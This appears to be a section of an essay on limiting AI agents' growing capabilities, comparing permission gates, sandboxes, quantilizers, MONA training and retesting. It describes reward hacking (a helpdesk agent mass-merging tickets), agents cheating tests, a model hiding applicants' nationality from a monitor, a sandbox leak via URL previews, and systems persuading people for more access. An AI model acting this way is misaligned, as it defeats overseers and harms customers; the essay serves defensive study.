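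Applying the principle to each tool separately is laborious. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a framework for organizations that use agents, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) point out that many tools do the same thing and that one tool can do many things. A single connection to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, can let an agent both read other people's proposed changes and make its own. Khoo and colleagues expect separate controls for every tool to become obsolete, inconsistent and too restrictive, so they would sort agents by kinds of action, such as making payments, running code or writing to outsiders on the organization's behalf. One rule can then cover every tool that makes payments. But their list also includes planning, so a system can move into a riskier class through either kind of growth, and the classification alone doesn't show which.

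The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists capabilities, propensities and affordances separately as sources of risk. The code is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to meet their obligations under the European Union's AI Act. It counts long-horizon planning and skill in using tools as capabilities, and access to tools and computing power as an affordance. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, this goes further than companies' existing methods of identifying risks.

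Under the Code, either kind of growth can require a new assessment. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, requires developers to update their risk report when a model's capabilities, propensities or affordances change materially, for example through further training, additional tools or more computing power while the model runs. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before the changed model reaches the market. The two kinds do not always have equal weight, because developers must define their levels of risk in terms of capabilities, while other measures are optional.

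The chapter also applies to very few companies. The experts who led its drafting assumed that its obligations would cover about 5 to 15 developers of the most advanced models. A company that runs a helpdesk agent on one of those models would benefit from the developer's tests, but nobody would have tested the model on the company's own tickets.

### What a sandbox guarantees

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines *complete isolation* as dividing a computer system into compartments between which neither information nor control can pass. An agent rarely works under complete isolation, because it has to receive tasks and return results. The glossary also defines *confinement*, which lets a program use data while ensuring that it can't release them. Most sandboxes for agents aim at something like confinement with a few approved openings, such as a list of sites that supply software packages.

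If a sandbox works as intended, the agent can carry out only strategies that use what is inside it and the approved openings, however well it plans. The sandbox therefore limits newly discovered uses of old actions as well as new actions, even those nobody has thought of.

The boundary does not prevent bad strategies inside it, such as the mass merge. A deployer can reduce the damage by giving the agent a copy to work on. If the helpdesk agent had changed only a copy of the ticket database and left a member of staff to apply the changes at the end of the shift, the mass merge would never have reached the real queue, but customers would have waited longer for answers.

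The guarantee also fails if the real boundary differs from the intended one. Suppose the company blocks every outside connection from the agent's computer, but the helpdesk software runs on another machine and fetches a preview of any web address in a ticket. The agent could send a customer's details to a stranger's website by putting them in a web address in a ticket, which the software would then fetch. A replay would have succeeded on the first day, so this is a discovered use of the permission to write in tickets. The company's list of what the agent could do was wrong.

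Better planning makes such gaps more dangerous because the agent is more likely to find them. A sandbox that contained one model was tested only against that model's ability to find gaps, so its success is weaker evidence that it will contain a more capable model. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended keeping protection mechanisms small and simple, which for a sandbox means having few enough openings that someone can check each one.

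### Narrower calls and better objectives

Many discovered uses depend on a call that does more than the job requires. The helpdesk software could limit each merge to one customer's tickets, and the gym's software could have limited cancellations to a member's own bookings. In both cases, the deployer or supplier could have worked out the limit from the purpose of the call, without foreseeing the discovered use.

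Saltzer and Schroeder's *protected subsystem* generalizes this idea. Outside programs can reach its data only by calling certain procedures at designated entry points, so the owner decides what each procedure accepts. A shell has no similarly narrow version.

Narrowing the calls an agent can make also blocks some legitimate work. If two employees of the same client report one fault separately, a person has to merge their tickets. The rule doesn't stop every abuse either, since the agent could still merge and close five unrelated complaints from one customer. The best measurement of this approach in the research on agents is indirect, because it tested attacks by outsiders. Checking the sensitive details of each call, in addition to the tool, cut successful attacks in the ToolFence tests from 24.0% to 5.1% with almost no loss of useful work, but the result may not carry over to an agent that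 devises its own tricks.

The company could instead repair the objective by counting only tickets whose customers confirm that their problem is solved. Neither the mass merge nor the withdrawal emails would then score anything. This one repair would deal with both the discovered use and the new action, whereas removing either permission alone left the agent with the other trick.

Farquhar and colleagues call such repairs "patching" and point out that they work only if the overseer can detect the bad behaviour. The company has to notice the mass merge before it can change the score. The new score will have flaws too, since an agent with email could pester customers until they confirmed. Baker and colleagues' penalty for leaving the arena worked, but in a simulator where the researchers could watch the agents run away. An agent that learns in a setting its overseers understand less well may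 find a similar trick without their noticing.

### Limiting the search

A deployer can often reduce an agent's thinking time, but the evidence that this prevents misuse is poor. Thinking time made no overall difference in AuthorizationBench, although the routes to misuse there were too obvious to show how it affects tricks that are hard to find.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more systematic limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, explains that an ordinary optimizer chooses the strategy with the highest expected score, however strange it is. Her alternative, a *quantilizer*, starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top few percent.

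Suppose a quantilizer picks from the top fraction q of a base distribution, which gives strategy s probability γ(s). Keeping only that fraction can raise the probability of any strategy by a factor of at most 1/q, so the quantilizer chooses s with probability at most γ(s)/q. For any harm that is never negative, the expected harm is then at most 1/q times what the base distribution would cause. Picking from the top 10% multiplies it by at most 10, and picking from the top 1% by at most 100. The proof doesn't depend on what the harm is, so the bound also covers harms that nobody listed.

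Suppose a human employee would carry out the mass merge in one shift out of 10,000. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of human shifts would do it in at most one shift out of 1,000, while a maximizer that knew the trick would do it every time. The limit also applies to new actions. If no employee in the base distribution has emailed customers, the quantilizer won't either, so the email permission will be harmless but useless until the company adds examples of people using it.

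The guarantee weakens when the agent chooses repeatedly. If it makes four choices in a shift and picks each from the top 10%, the four factors of 10 multiply to 10,000, and the bound no longer rules out a mass merge in every shift. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and that the method depends heavily on the base distribution. If a single harmful act would be catastrophic, even a tenfold increase in a small human risk may be too much.

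*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel (2017)* describes a small test in which an agent walked around a grid with one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. Empty tiles gave 0.1. An agent trained with Q-learning, a standard method, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent received a similar displayed reward but a much higher true reward, though its results varied much more.

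A simplified version shows why. An agent picks one of the high-scoring tiles at random and stays there. With one goal tile, it has an even chance of picking the corrupt tile, so its average true reward is 0.45. With four goal tiles, the average is 0.72. Any single run earns either 0.9 or nothing, which explains the variation. In the actual test, extra goal tiles also helped the quantilizer greatly but made no difference to Q-learning.

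### Removing the reward for long plans

Farquhar and colleagues' MONA changes what training reinforces without restricting the agent's actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early step credit for rewards that arrive later, so it can teach an agent to set up a trick now and collect the points later. MONA judges each step only by its immediate reward plus an *approval* score, an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be. If the overseer can't see why an agent would push a block in front of a camera, the step earns no approval, and the points from the second delivery don't count towards it. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer.

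They tested this on the Camera Dropbox grid and on two tasks with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older language model. In the first task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests were scored on whether they were correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It scored high in training but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the training score was lower but the code was better. Models tried the trick during both kinds of training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

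In the second task, the model had to judge invented loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. It first rewrote each application without the nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues arranged the data so that cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A second model penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

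After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the penalty. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its choice of words. For two applications that differed only in nationality, it described the English applicant's finances more negatively than the Welsh applicant's. When the researchers switched the nationalities in the applications, this model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA was unaffected, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

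A permission gate would miss this, because the model needed only the ability to write a summary. A monitor that read every word did not stop it either. MONA removed the model's reason to hide the information, so the researchers did not have to detect the hiding.

The method has limits that matter for deployers:

- It does not prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognizes the known tests and returns the expected answers, as some of the agents did in *ImpossibleBench*.
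- The approval must not depend on what actually happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues calculated it by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task, the model again learned to pass on the nationality.
- An agent may still try to mislead the overseer about a single step, or bring in a bad habit from other training.
- It also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found it.

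The MONA paper does not recommend the method for present systems and advises developers to improve monitoring first. A company that buys a finished model can't use MONA, because the method works only during training.

### Testing again after an upgrade

A deployer can retest whenever the model changes, even if permissions stay the same. In Cursor's results, Opus 4.8 gained far more than Opus 4.6 from the same access.

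The helpdesk company could run the old and new models on the same set of copied tickets with the same permissions. It should look at how the tickets left the queue as well as how many did, because merging tickets can raise the score without any improvement in the answers. It could repeat the comparison after increasing the agent's thinking time or changing the software around the model, since both affected behaviour in earlier experiments.

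A test that contains only known tricks will miss new ones. For this reason, the Code of Practice requires developers to include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. A deployer can also release the new model cautiously, giving it a small share of the work while staff check the results. Sharkey and colleagues recommend releasing AI systems in stages, and the same method suits an upgrade. But retesting only detects newly discovered uses, and preventing them requires other measures.

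### The measures compared

| Measure | Kind of growth it limits | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing every new grant | New actions | Reviewers' time and slower changes | Argued by Sharkey and colleagues and Stix and colleagues |
| Least privilege | New actions, and discovered uses that need a withheld action | Less useful work | Tested: hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* nearly ended cheating |
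| Sandbox | Both, if the boundary works as intended | Loss of live data and services | Follows logically; Cursor's stricter setup tested part of it |
| Narrower calls | Discovered uses that need the wider call | Some legitimate requests refused | Indirect: ToolFence's tests against outside attackers |
| Repairing the objective | Both, for the flaw repaired | Somebody must notice the flaw first | Worked in hide-and-seek for one flaw |
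| Less thinking time | Discovered uses, in principle | Worse work on hard tasks | No overall effect in AuthorizationBench |
| Quantilizers | Both, relative to the base distribution | The best strategies, and the work of building the distribution | Proof and a small grid test |
| MONA | Tricks of several steps learned in training | Good strategies that overseers don't understand | Tested in three small environments by Farquhar and colleagues |
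| Retesting after upgrades | Detects discovered uses | Repeated testing | Argued; Cursor's results show why it is needed |

### Why deployers don't simply grant less

An enforced limit on actions bounds both kinds of growth, but even very tight permissions don't make the other measures unnecessary, because a useful agent needs some of the actions that make its failures possible. The helpdesk agent, for example, needs the merge action to deal with duplicates.

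Tight limits also reduce the useful work a system does. This happened in *ImpossibleBench* when agents could not see the tests, and in ToolFence when the system could not grant extra permissions during a task. Stix and colleagues concede that their limits make a system less useful, and they expect economic pressure to loosen those limits as AI systems become more capable.

That pressure is already visible in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, an October 2026 report on a survey of 1,100 people who make decisions about computing and security. Of those surveyed, 70% now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, yet only about a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for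 any option. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio said that firms put off setting limits until they understand the agent better, and then rarely get round to it. Illumio sells security products, so he has an interest in the problem, but he suggests only starting with the agent that can reach the most sensitive data, writing down the three or four things it needs to do, and limiting it to those.

Limits that people find too troublesome may not last. Saltzer and Schroeder included ease of use among their design principles. If a company requires staff to approve every merge, they may soon do so without reading the changes.

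### Whether gates only delay a capable system

The opposite objection is that gates are futile because a sufficiently capable system will find a way around them. Stix and colleagues think future systems may persuade or compel people to grant more access, or get past the limits in ways nobody can yet foresee.

A better planner can exploit a gap or a person's bad judgment, but it can't use a connection that doesn't exist. The objection is therefore strongest against gates with many openings and approvals that depend on one person. For the most dangerous actions, a deployer can reduce the influence of persuasion by using fixed rules or by requiring two people to approve. The two-person requirement follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles. Neither step removes the risk that the rule contains a mistake.

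Current evidence, such as the effect of hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench*, doesn't suggest that gates are useless. A gate can also warn the company. If the helpdesk software refuses a merge across ten customers and records the attempt, the company can learn about the trick before it affects any customer. But somebody has to read the records, and in the Help Net Security report only 49% of respondents could see and audit every action their agents took, although 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI used their data and systems.

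How much a deployer should rely on a gate therefore depends on what would happen if it failed once. The helpdesk company can tolerate one failure and close the gap afterward. For a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, Stix and colleagues would not deploy an AI system, whatever its benefits and safeguards.
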